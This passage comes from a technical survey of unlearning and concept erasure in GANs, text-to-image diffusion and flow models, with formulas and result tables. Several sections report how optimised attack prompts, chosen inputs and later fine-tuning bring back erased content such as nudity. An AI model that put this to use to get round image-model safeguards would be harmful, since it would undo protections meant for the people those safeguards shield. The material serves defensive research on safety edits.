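| Zeros (MNIST digits) | 11% | 0.008% | 0.006% | 0.005% | 8 |
| Airplanes (CIFAR-10) | 13% | 0.75% | 0.76% | 1.16% | 30 |
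| Airplanes (STL-10) | 6.2% | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 40 |

A single pass brought the CIFAR-10 rate below 4 percent. The classifier's gradient contains the most information, but it gave the best result only on digits, and on photographs a plain list did as well or better. Kong and Chaudhuri suggest that the gradient worked best on digits because their digit classifier was almost perfect, which made its gradient accurate.

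The mixing weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between removal and quality. In the classifier version, raising $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.95 put fewer unwanted images among the fakes. This increased the share of airplanes left from 1.3 to 4.3 percent but improved the FID from 33.7 to 26.9.

Retraining without airplanes and similar images left 6.2 percent airplanes, as mentioned earlier. Kong and Chaudhuri ran the same comparison for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and retraining always left more of the unwanted class than 30 passes of redaction did:

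| Deleted class | Original GAN | Retrained | Redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12.9% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Automobile | 1.5% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| Cat | 15.8% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Deer | 16.8% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Ship | 10.3% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

As with airplanes, classifier mistakes probably make retraining look worse than it is. A GAN trained without deer is unlikely to generate deer in a tenth of its images, but it may generate blurred brown animals that the classifier counts as deer. The original GAN also seems to have been a weak generator, since the classifier labeled 17 percent of its images as deer and under 2 percent as automobiles, though each class makes up a tenth of the training data.

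The redacted models also had better image quality, with an FID of 29.7 after removing deer compared with 40.0 for retraining. This may be partly because deleting similar images left the retrained GAN with less data, and because the redacted GAN had trained for 230 passes in total.

### Adapting a copy and moving away from it

Tiwary and colleagues designed Adapt-then-Unlearn to work without the training set, which redaction requires. They tested it on StyleGAN2, a much better generator than those in the redaction experiments. They generated 1,000 images with the model and used a classifier, in place of a human user, to sort them into flagged and unflagged. When the feature to remove is a single digit, this gives roughly 100 flagged images.

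The method first trains a copy of the GAN on the flagged images until the copy generates only unwanted images. The difference between the copy's weights $\theta_N$ and the original weights $\theta_G$ gives a direction in which unwanted images become more common, so moving the original weights in the opposite direction should make such images rarer.

To limit catastrophic forgetting with so few images, Tiwary and colleagues use elastic weight consolidation, following *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2020). It adds a penalty for moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from its original value:

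$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}} = \kappa \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{G,i})^2$$

$F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's fit to the data changes when that weight changes. If one weight has an $F_i$ of 100 and another has 1, moving the first costs 100 times as much as moving the second by the same amount. The copy therefore learns the flagged feature mostly through weights that matter less for drawing a coherent image. (The paper prints the formula without the square, presumably by mistake, since the penalty could then fall below zero without limit.)

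Once they have the copy, the simplest option is to extend the line from $\theta_N$ through $\theta_G$ and use weights further along it. This removed 95 percent of the ones from a digit generator but raised the FID from 5.4 to 41. Tiwary and colleagues instead train the original GAN on the unflagged images, with the usual contest between generator and discriminator, and add a repulsion loss that pushes its weights away from the copy's. With $d = \|\theta - \theta_N\|$ for the distance between the two sets of weights, they tried three versions:

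$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inverse}} = \frac{1}{d^2} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{negative}} = -d^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exponential}} = e^{-\alpha d^2}$$

The negative version pushes harder the further the weights have moved and has no minimum, like negative likelihood in text. The inverse version pushes hard only when the weights are close to the copy's. The exponential version pushes hardest at $d = 1/\sqrt{2\alpha}$, then fades to almost nothing, which leaves adversarial training against the discriminator to restore image quality. The exponential version gave the largest reduction in most tests.

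Most of the removal comes from training on the unflagged images. That training alone removed 85 percent of the hats from a face generator, and adding repulsion raised the figure to 94 percent without worsening FID. For bangs, repulsion raised it from about 80 to 90 percent. Repulsion thus removed half or more of the hats and bangs that remained.

Distance between weights is only an indirect sign that the outputs differ. Tiwary and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions and with suitable measures of difference, that the outputs of the two models can differ by no more than their weights do. This means that close weights guarantee similar outputs, but two networks with quite different weights can still generate the same hats.

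### Adapt-then-Unlearn against retraining

Tiwary and colleagues also trained new GANs on data without the unwanted images. The table compares these with the exponential version of their method. "Removed" is the percentage drop in the number of flagged images, measured on samples of 15,000.

| Unwanted feature | Retrained: removed | Retrained: FID | Adapted: removed | Adapted: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
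| Digit 1 | 98.8% | 4.9 | 99.3% | 9.7 |
| Digit 4 | 98.6% | 5.2 | 96.2% | 10.2 |
| Digit 8 | 99.7% | 4.8 | 95.2% | 8.9 |
| Cats | 93.4% | 12.5 | 95.8% | 16.5 |
| Dogs | 86.0% | 5.7 | 79.2% | 9.3 |
| Wild animals | 88.6% | 15.2 | 89.1% | 19.7 |
| Bangs | 84.5% | 7.6 | 90.5% | 11.2 |
| Hats | 98.7% | 6.4 | 94.4% | 9.5 |
| Baldness | 72.1% | 7.2 | 94.0% | 11.1 |
| Eyeglasses | 58.6% | 6.5 | 93.6% | 9.7 |

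Adaptation removed more than retraining in six of the ten cases, but its FID was three to five points worse every time.

The figures for retraining on eyeglasses and baldness are low even though those models trained on faces without the feature. Classifier errors probably account for much of this. Suppose that 5 percent of the original faces have eyeglasses, and that the classifier catches all of them but also flags 2 percent of the other faces. It then flags 6.9 percent of the original model's output. It would still flag 2 percent of the output of a new model that never generates eyeglasses, a reduction of only 71 percent. The adapted model can score better because it trained on images that the same classifier had passed, so it also learned to avoid the false alarms.

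The gap in image quality comes partly from the training images. Tiwary and colleagues also tried using labelled images from the original dataset for both steps, instead of the 1,000 generated ones. This removed about as many cats and bangs as before, but the FID improved from 16.5 to 11.9 for cats and from 11.2 to 10.0 for bangs. The FID for cats is slightly better than retraining achieved. The 1,000 generated images seem to be enough to remove a feature but too few to preserve the model's full quality.

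Tiwary and colleagues also compared their method with the checker version of redaction, using the same simple GAN for both. On three digits, their method removed 98.7 to 99.2 percent and redaction removed 96.5 to 98.1 percent. This is weak evidence that their method is better, because Kong and Chaudhuri's own redaction results for the same digits work out to reductions of 97.3 to nearly 100 percent.

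### Features that occur together

Unlike a digit, which is either a one or an eight, a face has many features, and some of them tend to occur together. In the face data, bangs are much more common among women. Suppose a model generates 500 women and 500 men, and 150 of the women and 20 of the men have bangs. Discarding every face with bangs leaves 350 women and 480 men, so the share of women falls from 50 to 42 percent. The restricted distribution therefore changes the gender balance even when the classifier makes no mistakes. A developer who wants to keep the balance needs a different target, in which each woman with bangs becomes a woman without them.

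The same correlation affects training. In this example, 88 percent of the flagged faces are women, so a copy trained on them learns to generate women as well as bangs. Moving away from the copy's weights therefore reduces both. When Tiwary and colleagues extended the line between the two sets of weights, the GAN stopped generating bangs but produced more men. Their full method changed the balance of men and women much less, probably because the unflagged training images still included many women.

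*Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* describes a method that gives each flagged face its own replacement. It averages the random inputs that produced faces with the feature and subtracts the average of those that produced faces without it. The difference is a direction in the input space that represents the feature. When a new input lies too far along that direction, the method moves it back to a threshold and uses a frozen copy of the GAN to generate the corresponding image. It then trains the GAN to produce that image from the unmoved input. For all other inputs, it trains the GAN to reproduce the frozen copy's output.

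With a face generator called ProgGAN, the adaptation lowered the share of faces with bangs from 6.7 to 0.4 percent, and the share with beards from 3.0 to 1.0 percent. Models trained without those features had almost the same rates, 0.5 and 1.0 percent. The adaptation took ten minutes on four graphics processors, compared with three days on eight for a model trained without the feature. However, the paper's main text describes training that model from scratch, while its appendix describes further training of the original model, so this may not be a true comparison with retraining.

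The direction for a feature can still include other features. In a user study, 13 people each spent about five minutes marking eyeglasses in 500 generated faces, and the researchers adapted a separate StyleGAN to each person's marks. The participants then compared faces generated from the same input before and after the adaptation. They saw no change except to the eyeglasses in 45 percent of pairs, changes to one or two other features in 43 percent, and changes to more than two in 12 percent. People with eyeglasses in the training photographs tend to be older, so removing the eyeglasses also made some faces look younger. Replacing each face separately gives the right kind of target, but averaging a few hundred marked images can't separate eyeglasses from age if the two usually appear together.

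Someone who can choose the random inputs can also bring the feature back. An automated search for small changes to the inputs that would produce bangs raised their share from 1.0 to 5.5 percent in the adapted model and from 3.5 to 14.3 percent in the original. A second classifier measured these rates, so they don't simply reflect inputs that fooled the classifier guiding the search.

### One-step flow models

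Some recent flow models turn noise into an image in a single pass, as a GAN does, so methods that alter individual denoising steps don't carry over easily to them. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Choi, An and colleagues, 2026) uses an approach similar to the GAN methods. The method averages the features of 512 photographs from the unwanted class. During training, the loss penalizes generated images whose features are close to that average. It penalizes other images less heavily, for differing from the original model's output for the same noise. A second network, similar to a discriminator, keeps the output as a whole close to the original model's.

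Choi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing automobiles, frogs and ships in separate runs, and scored the results with classifiers that were not used in training. The average reduction was 85.5 percent for one flow model, CTM, and 92.4 percent for another, MeanFlow. The FID rose from 4.6 to 7.0 for CTM and from 8.0 to 19.5 for MeanFlow, so the larger reduction came with much more damage to the other images. They did not train new models without the unwanted classes, so we can't tell from their figures whether adaptation matches retraining for this kind of generator.

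## Erasing a concept from a text-to-image model

Most image generators now take a written prompt as well as noise, so the unwanted content usually has a name. Training can change what the model draws when that name appears, which researchers call concept erasure. The concept may be nudity, guns, a painter's style or one person's face. But erasing the link to a name is not enough, because other prompts can produce the same content. Some of the nudity test prompts in *Erased but Recoverable*, such as one for an oil painting of "full-body women", never mention nudity.

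### How a prompt steers the image

In a typical model, a text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. At every step, a network called the denoiser uses these vectors to predict the noise in $z_t$, a compressed version of the image. After the last step, a decoder expands the result into pixels.

The prompt enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn each token's vector $p$ into a key $W_K p$ and a value $W_V p$. Each region of the image has a query vector, which the layer compares with all the keys. The region receives an average of the values, weighted towards the tokens whose keys best match its query. In a picture of "a woman in a red hat", the regions above the face might get most of their information from "red" and "hat".

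The software usually exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and extends the difference:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\bigl[\varepsilon(z_t, c) - \varepsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

Classifier-free guidance takes the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, multiplies it by $\alpha$, and adds the result to the prediction without the prompt. A common value for $\alpha$ is 7.5. If the prediction for one point is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the software uses $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.1 = 0.95$.

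An edit can change the text encoder, the cross-attention matrices or the rest of the denoiser. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a few components of the text encoder control attributes that are spread widely across the denoiser, which makes the encoder attractive for precise edits. But the denoiser can still generate the unwanted content after such an edit, so anyone with the weights could undo the edit by restoring the original encoder.

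### Training the denoiser away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and others published in 2023, trains the denoiser by turning guidance around. A frozen copy of the original model, $\varepsilon_0$, supplies the target:

$$\varepsilon^* = \varepsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \lambda\,\bigl[\varepsilon_0(z_t, c) - \varepsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \bigl\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \varepsilon^*\bigr\|^2$$

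Here $c$ is the concept's name and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In the example above, $\lambda = 1$ gives a target of 0.1 instead of 0.3. When someone later uses the concept's name, guidance amplifies the reversed difference and gives −0.55 instead of 0.95, so each step moves the image away from the concept. The developer supplies only the name, and the training uses no classifier.

One weakness, as Kong and Chaudhuri point out, is that the new prediction is a simple combination of the old ones, so someone might be able to calculate the original prediction from it.

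ESD also doesn't specify what the model should draw instead, and the restricted distribution gives no useful target for prompts that ask for the concept. Many methods therefore choose a replacement, called an anchor, and train the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to the anchor. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) note in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that this choice is subjective. "Barack Obama" could be replaced with "person" or "U.S. president", depending on how much the developer wants to keep.

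A concept can be far from its anchor in the model's internal representation. Closing the gap then takes large changes to the weights, which can damage related concepts. Chatthee and colleagues give the example of Will Smith, whose likeness may suffer when a developer erases Barack Obama, and they regard this problem as unsolved. Their own method trains only the cross-attention matrices and limits how far the concept has to move. Let $W_0$ be an original matrix, $W$ the trained one, $p_e$ the vector of the concept and $p_g$ that of the anchor. The two main losses are

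$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = \max\bigl(\cos(Wp_e, W_0p_e) - m_{\text{push}},\, 0\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} = \max\left(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\cos(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)},\, 0\right)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The push loss moves the concept away from its old position and stops once the similarity is below $m_{\text{push}}$. The pull loss makes the concept keep a set share of its original similarity to the anchor. Suppose that share is 80 percent and the anchor is "professional". "Nurse", with an original similarity of 0.9, has to stay above 0.72, while "street performer", with 0.4, only has to stay above 0.32.

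On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Chatthee and colleagues' method balanced erasure and preservation better than earlier methods for celebrities, painters' styles and items such as Mickey Mouse. For nudity, it did about as well as an earlier method based on preference training. It needs no images and uses classifiers only to measure the results.

### Starting from a few images

Some unwanted content has no name that the model would recognise, such as a new logo or a private person's face. Pictures can define it instead. Textual inversion, introduced in 2022, uses a few pictures to add something to a model. It leaves all the weights alone, invents a word and adjusts that word's vector $v$ until the denoiser predicts the noise in the pictures well:

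$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v))\bigr\|^2$$

where $c(v)$ is the encoding of a prompt that contains the new word.

*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) tests whether a modified form of textual inversion can make a model forget a concept. The method updates the text encoder using a few real images.

Reversing this procedure is hard. The most direct approach is to train the encoder to make the denoiser's error on the pictures as large as possible. Like negative likelihood for text, that objective has no natural end point, and a model can reach a high error by drawing noise, so either the number of steps or a second loss has to limit the damage. A few pictures also define the concept poorly. If all four photographs of a man show him on a beach, nothing in them specifies that training should erase the man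 and keep the beach. The GAN experiments had the same trouble separating eyeglasses from age.

A larger set of varied images makes the concept clearer, and the original model can generate these images. SHACE, the method in *Erased but Recoverable*, first has Stable Diffusion generate 200 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a gun", which takes about three minutes. If a classifier for the concept exists, it filters out images that don't clearly show it. SHACE then trains the denoiser with ESD's loss, using noisy versions of the images and a blend of several prompts about the concept.

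The images and blended prompts matter most against people who try to get around the erasure. Removing them raised the success rate of ordinary gun prompts only from 0 to 2 percent, but it raised the rate for prompts optimised by a program from 10 to 36 percent.

### Changing only the encoding of the prompt

Kong and Chaudhuri's 2023 method makes a model treat an unwanted prompt $c$ like a harmless one, $\hat{c}$. It trains only the conditioning network $H$, which turns a prompt into input for the generator.

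Erasing a digit from a model that draws digits on request takes no training if the model stores a separate column of numbers for each digit. Copying the column for 8 over the column for 3 makes every request for a 3 produce an 8 and leaves the other nine digits unchanged.

Sentences are harder, because the network has to give very different encodings to sentences that differ by a word or two. Kong and Chaudhuri therefore train a new network $H'$ with the loss

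$$\min_{H'}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\ \text{harmless}}\,\|H'(c) - H(c)\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{c\ \text{unwanted}}\,\|H'(c) - H(\hat{c})\|$$

and give it extra layers so that it can make these distinctions. Their text-to-image GAN draws a small picture and enlarges it twice, with a separate conditioning network for each stage, so they train the three networks in order. The unwanted prompts can come from a list or from a classifier that flags prompts instead of images.

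Kong and Chaudhuri also removed voices from a diffusion model that produces speech from a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment. The voices were not in the training data, so training a new model on filtered data would not have helped. They report that the adapted model suppressed the chosen voices and still produced high-quality speech.

Adapting the speech model took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while its original training took two to three days on eight. Adapting the text-to-image model took about half an hour, compared with more than a day for its original training.

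Farashah and colleagues also change only the encoding, but they don't assign each prompt a particular replacement. They had a language model write 50 prompts that describe nudity and five safe versions of each, which makes 250 pairs and requires no images. "Topless woman in garden", for example, goes with "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small discriminator $D$, like that of a GAN, learns to tell which kind of prompt a token's vector came from. The text encoder trains against it with the loss

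$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\lambda_{\text{adv}}}{T_c} \sum_{t} \log\bigl(1 - D(h^c_t)\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{pres}}}{T_a} \sum_{t} \bigl(1 - \cos(h^a_t, h^{a,0}_t)\bigr)$$

Here $h^c_t$ and $h^a_t$ are the vectors for token $t$ of the unwanted and the safe prompt, $T_c$ and $T_a$ are the prompts' lengths, and $h^{a,0}_t$ is the safe prompt's vector in the original encoder. The first term makes unwanted prompts look like safe ones to the discriminator, and the second keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds.

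A short argument explains why this should work. The denoiser gets only the encodings, so if it draws nudity more often for one group of prompts, the encodings of the two groups must differ in some way. Let $R_c$ and $R_a$ be the rates of nudity for unwanted and safe prompts. Farashah and colleagues prove that

$$R_c \le R_a + \max_{\eta}\,\bigl|\Pr(\eta \text{ flags an unwanted prompt}) - \Pr(\eta \text{ flags a safe prompt})\bigr|$$

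where $\eta$ ranges over a sufficiently rich family of classifiers that see only the encodings. If the best of them flags 55 percent of the unwanted prompts and 50 percent of the safe ones, the rate of nudity can be at most five percentage points higher for the unwanted prompts. The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the two groups, and a small discriminator may miss a difference that the denoiser can still use.

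In language models, training on just the flagged words preserved more of the model's behaviour. When Farashah and colleagues applied the discriminator only to the words that express nudity, image quality was also slightly better, but the success rate on one set of attack prompts rose from 1.2 to 28.3 percent. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so in "a nude woman in a forest" the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also contain some information about "nude".

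The exact wording of the safe prompts mattered much less. With safe prompts that left out the word for nudity without mentioning clothes, the same success rate was 4 percent.

### A separate adapter for each prompt

An ordinary LoRA adapter changes the model in the same way for every prompt. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another, to produce a different set of LoRA matrices for each prompt. For an unwanted prompt, the matrices redirect the image towards an anchor, so that "a cat" might give a forest. For other prompts, they should be close to zero and leave the model unchanged.

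The target for an unwanted concept $c$ with anchor $c_m$ resembles ESD's, with the anchor in place of the empty prompt:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}} = \varepsilon_0(z_t, c_m) - \gamma\,\bigl[\varepsilon_0(z_t, c) - \varepsilon_0(z_t, c_m)\bigr]$$

One way to train the hypernetwork would be to make a LoRA adapter for every concept and have the network copy them. Wójcik and colleagues avoid this by giving the hypernetwork $H$ a step number $s$ as well as the concept. They require each step to match one step of ordinary training:

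$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}} = \bigl\|H(c, s+1) - H(c, s) + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\bigr\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the squared distance from the target, $\theta$ the current LoRA weights and $\eta$ the step size. A second loss keeps the output for harmless concepts at its starting value. The developer writes lists of concepts to forget and to keep, or has a chatbot write them. No classifier guides the training.

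A single hypernetwork can erase many concepts. Wójcik and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once, and a face-recognition program then identified them in 0.5 percent of the images that were meant to show them. It still recognised 100 other celebrities 86 percent of the time. But the hypernetwork has to run for every new prompt, and because it remains separate from the generator, someone with the weights could leave it out as easily as they could leave out a filter. Chatthee and colleagues exclude removable modules from their comparisons for this reason.

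### Results on the I2P prompts

I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users, covering seven kinds of inappropriate content. To measure nudity, researchers generate an image for each prompt and count the exposed body parts that NudeNet finds. The table shows some of the results that Wójcik and colleagues collected for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for FLUX.1 [dev], a newer and larger model. They measured FID (lower is better) and the CLIP score (higher is better) on ordinary captions. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training, and MACE combines LoRA adapters.

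| Method | SD 1.4: body parts | FID | CLIP | FLUX.1: body parts | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 743 | 14.1 | 31.3 | 605 | 21.3 | 30.9 |
| ESD | 123 | 15.1 | 30.2 | 506 | 23.1 | 28.4 |
| UCE | 182 | 14.1 | 30.9 | 173 | 30.7 | 24.6 |
| MACE | 111 | 13.4 | 29.4 | 256 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| UnHype | 8 | 13.5 | 31.4 | 32 | 22.2 | 31.2 |

(For Stable Diffusion, the ESD row gives the stronger of two versions.)

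UnHype cut NudeNet detections by 99 percent on the older model and 95 percent on FLUX, with little change in either quality score. Its training did not use NudeNet's flags, so the counts are a fairly independent check.

One image can contain several exposed body parts, so the original model's 743 detections come from at most 16 percent of its images. About half of the detections are armpits, bellies and feet. Farashah and colleagues report eight remaining detections for their text-encoder method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a reduction of more than 99 percent, which implies that their original model had over 800. Kumar and colleagues' reward-based experiments started from 646. The settings evidently affect the count a good deal, so small differences between papers mean little.

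I2P covers more than nudity, and in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that also detects content such as violence, hate and self-harm. It flagged 35.6 percent of the original model's images, 12.2 percent after ESD and 5.7 percent after TRCE, a newer training method. Their own method, which steers the model without fine-tuning, reached 5.2 percent. ESD's effect varied by category. It reduced the rate for hate from 21 to 3.5 percent, but the rate for illegal activity only from 19 to 17 percent. Cai and colleagues argue that broad concepts are harder to erase because they take many forms. For example, a method for erasing violence may stop the model from drawing blood but not riots and gunfights.

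Attack prompts are a much harder test than I2P. Farashah and colleagues used three published collections of them, and the prompts succeeded 93 percent of the time on average against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. That rate fell to 43 percent after UCE, 33 percent after ESD and 1.1 percent after their own method. AdvUnlearn, an earlier method that trains the text encoder against optimised attacks, reached 1.4 percent but needs about 15 hours of training. Attacks still succeeded more than 30 percent of the time against every method that disturbed ordinary images less than theirs, as measured by FID. This suggests that making a model resistant to attacks still reduces image quality somewhat.

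A model can also pass a test by failing to draw anything useful. When Farashah and colleagues erased up to ten celebrities, they checked how many of the images meant to show them contained a face at all. After ESD, only 66 to 74 percent did, so part of its apparent success came from images without faces. Their own method produced a face at least 97 percent of the time, and an unrecognisable face is a better result than no face. But erasing more people also did more damage. The face-recognition program could still identify 90 percent of other celebrities after one erasure, the same as in the original model, and 83 percent after ten.

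### Flow transformers and language models that output images

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are flow models built on transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They process text and image tokens together instead of using separate cross-attention layers, so methods designed for those layers need changes. Older methods have mixed results on these models, as the I2P table shows. ESD left 17 percent of the detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 84 percent on FLUX. UCE removed most of the detections on FLUX, but the CLIP score of FLUX's images, which measures how well they match their captions, fell by about a fifth.

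Wójcik and colleagues also had to adapt their own method for FLUX. On Stable Diffusion, they apply the LoRA matrices only to the prediction with the prompt. FLUX often doesn't make a separate prediction without the prompt, so they apply the matrices to the whole process.

Methods that change only the text encoder need less modification. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three encoders, and Farashah and colleagues trained each against its own discriminator. Attacks then succeeded 7.5 percent of the time, down from 43 percent. FLUX.1 [dev] uses two encoders of the same design, so they loaded the adapted encoders into it without further training. The results measured with NudeNet were disappointing, but many of the images it flagged showed clothed people, so the team also checked the same images with a second model, LlavaGuard.

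| Attack prompts | NudeNet: original | NudeNet: adapted | LlavaGuard: original | LlavaGuard: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 0.8% |

Both classifiers detected less nudity with the adapted encoders, but their estimates of how much there was originally differ widely. The true rates may lie between the two, and measuring them would require human raters.

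Some language models can also generate images. The experiments in this section did not include any, so we can only guess how well the methods would transfer. If the model generates an image as a series of tokens, each token has a probability, and the losses for text could apply. But a nude figure spans many tokens that are harmless on their own, so the flag would have to cover the whole image. If the language model instead passes its internal representation to a diffusion model, that representation serves as the prompt's encoding. Editing the language model might then also change how it answers ordinary questions.

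### What later fine-tuning does to the erasure

People often fine-tune a downloaded image model to draw their own pet or imitate a style. This can unintentionally bring back erased content. Safety-trained language models have the same weakness.

*Erased but Recoverable* tested this with four pictures of a dog. The researchers erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods and then taught each model to draw the dog with three common customisation techniques. The table shows how often prompts produced nudity. The last column gives the results for optimised prompts before and after customisation with DreamBooth, which learns a subject from a few pictures.

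| Erasure method | Before customising | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% | 76% → 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% | 86% → 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% | 12% → 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% | 38% → 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 14% → 26% |

Before customisation, Co-Erasing appeared as effective as SHACE. Afterwards, nearly a third of ordinary prompts and three quarters of optimised ones produced the erased concept. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this. Other erased concepts also returned, though often less strongly. After erasure with ESD, DreamBooth customisation raised the success rate from 2 to 24 percent for gun prompts and from 2 to 8 percent for Van Gogh's style. All the rates for ordinary gun and Van Gogh prompts are multiples of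 2 percent, which suggests about 50 images per test, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

ResAlign, an earlier method, simulates later fine-tuning during the erasure. SHACE instead keeps some of the model's heads fixed during the erasure. Heads are units that work in parallel within a cross-attention layer. To choose which ones to fix, the researchers customised the original model on unrelated subjects and found the 30 heads whose output changed least. They reason that customisation moves these heads back towards their original behaviour, so an erasure that depends on changing them won't last.

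Protecting heads clearly helped. After customisation, the success rate for gun prompts rose from 0 to 34 percent without protection, but only from 0 to 6 percent with it. The evidence that the heads' stability explains this is weaker. Protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones also kept the rate after customisation to 4 percent. Protecting the stable heads worked better against optimised prompts, which succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for random heads and 38 percent for the least stable. But most of that gap existed before customisation. Limiting how much of the model the erasure can change may therefore matter more than which heads are protected.

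The protected model still learned to draw the dog, about as accurately as an unedited model that had seen the same four pictures. More customisation did not undo the erasure, and the rate for gun prompts was still only 8 percent after three times as many training steps. However, the researchers do not expect SHACE to withstand deliberate fine-tuning on the erased concept. Farashah and colleagues likewise leave such attacks to future work.

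In an earlier study, *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited models with UCE to remove unsafe content and then fine-tuned them for other purposes. Human raters, rather than a detector, judged one image for each of 50 I2P prompts. For FLUX.1 [schnell], a faster version of FLUX, they found 11 unsafe images from the original model and 3 from the edited one. After fine-tuning, the edited model produced 7, close to the 9 from a model fine-tuned without any edit. Most of the edit's benefit had gone, although the samples are small.

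Their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on 1,220 pictures in the style of the Naruto comics raised the number of unsafe images from 2 to between 5 and 11, depending on the technique. But the model's built-in filter replaces images it classifies as unsafe with black ones. The edited model produced 7 black images before the fine-tuning and between 0 and 4 afterwards. Some of the additional unsafe images may therefore be ones the filter would previously have hidden, perhaps because it detects nudity less well in drawings. FLUX produced no black images, so its results are better evidence that the erasure itself weakened.

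He and colleagues recommend repeating the edit after any fine-tuning. That is practical for a company that customises its own model, but the original developer can't make other users do it.

### Deployed practice

Black Forest Labs, the company that makes FLUX, said in February 2026 that it filters known abuse images out of its training data and then suppresses concepts by targeted fine-tuning. The outside researchers who made the measurements of FLUX above had no version of the model without these safeguards, so they couldn't determine how much the fine-tuning contributed. To compare the fine-tuning with the published methods, outsiders would need to know the loss, the number of examples, and the flagged rates before and after.

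The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of the AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

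## How training from scratch on filtered data differs

A developer can instead remove the unwanted content from the training data and train a new model from random weights. In the GAN experiments, adaptation often suppressed a feature at least as well as retraining did. Those GANs took only days to train, while a large language model takes weeks or months and is trained on hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

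Training a new model on the small dataset used for adaptation doesn't remove the need for pre-training, which supplies almost everything the adapted model can do. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes an adaptation that keeps a model's abilities in one chosen field and suppresses everything else. When the researchers trained a model from random weights on the same data, it scored nearly 0 percent because it had not even learned to write sentences.

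| | Adapting a pretrained generator | Training from scratch on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Items to flag | Usually tens to thousands of outputs | Every document or token in the corpus |
| Computation | Minutes to days on a few processors | All of pre-training, plus the filter |
| When the developer must know what to suppress | At any time, even years after pre-training | Before pre-training starts |
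| What the model still knows | Almost everything it knew before | Little about a subject that the filter removed thoroughly |
| Changing the decision later | Adapt again, or leave out the LoRA matrices | Train again to remove more, or continue training to put a subject back |

The computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it processes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Fine-tuning such a model on 1,000 replies of 100 tokens, with three passes through the data, would take 300,000 tokens, or nearly two million times fewer. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their filtering classifier used only 0.83 percent as much computation as training one model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. Filtering therefore adds little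 computation for a company that is about to train a new model anyway, but anyone else would have to train a new model to benefit from it.

### How flags enter pre-training

The simplest method is to drop every flagged document. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models without knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 biology documents, then searched the corpus for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their strictest filter discarded every match, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the matches in the last stage of training and kept nearly half of them.

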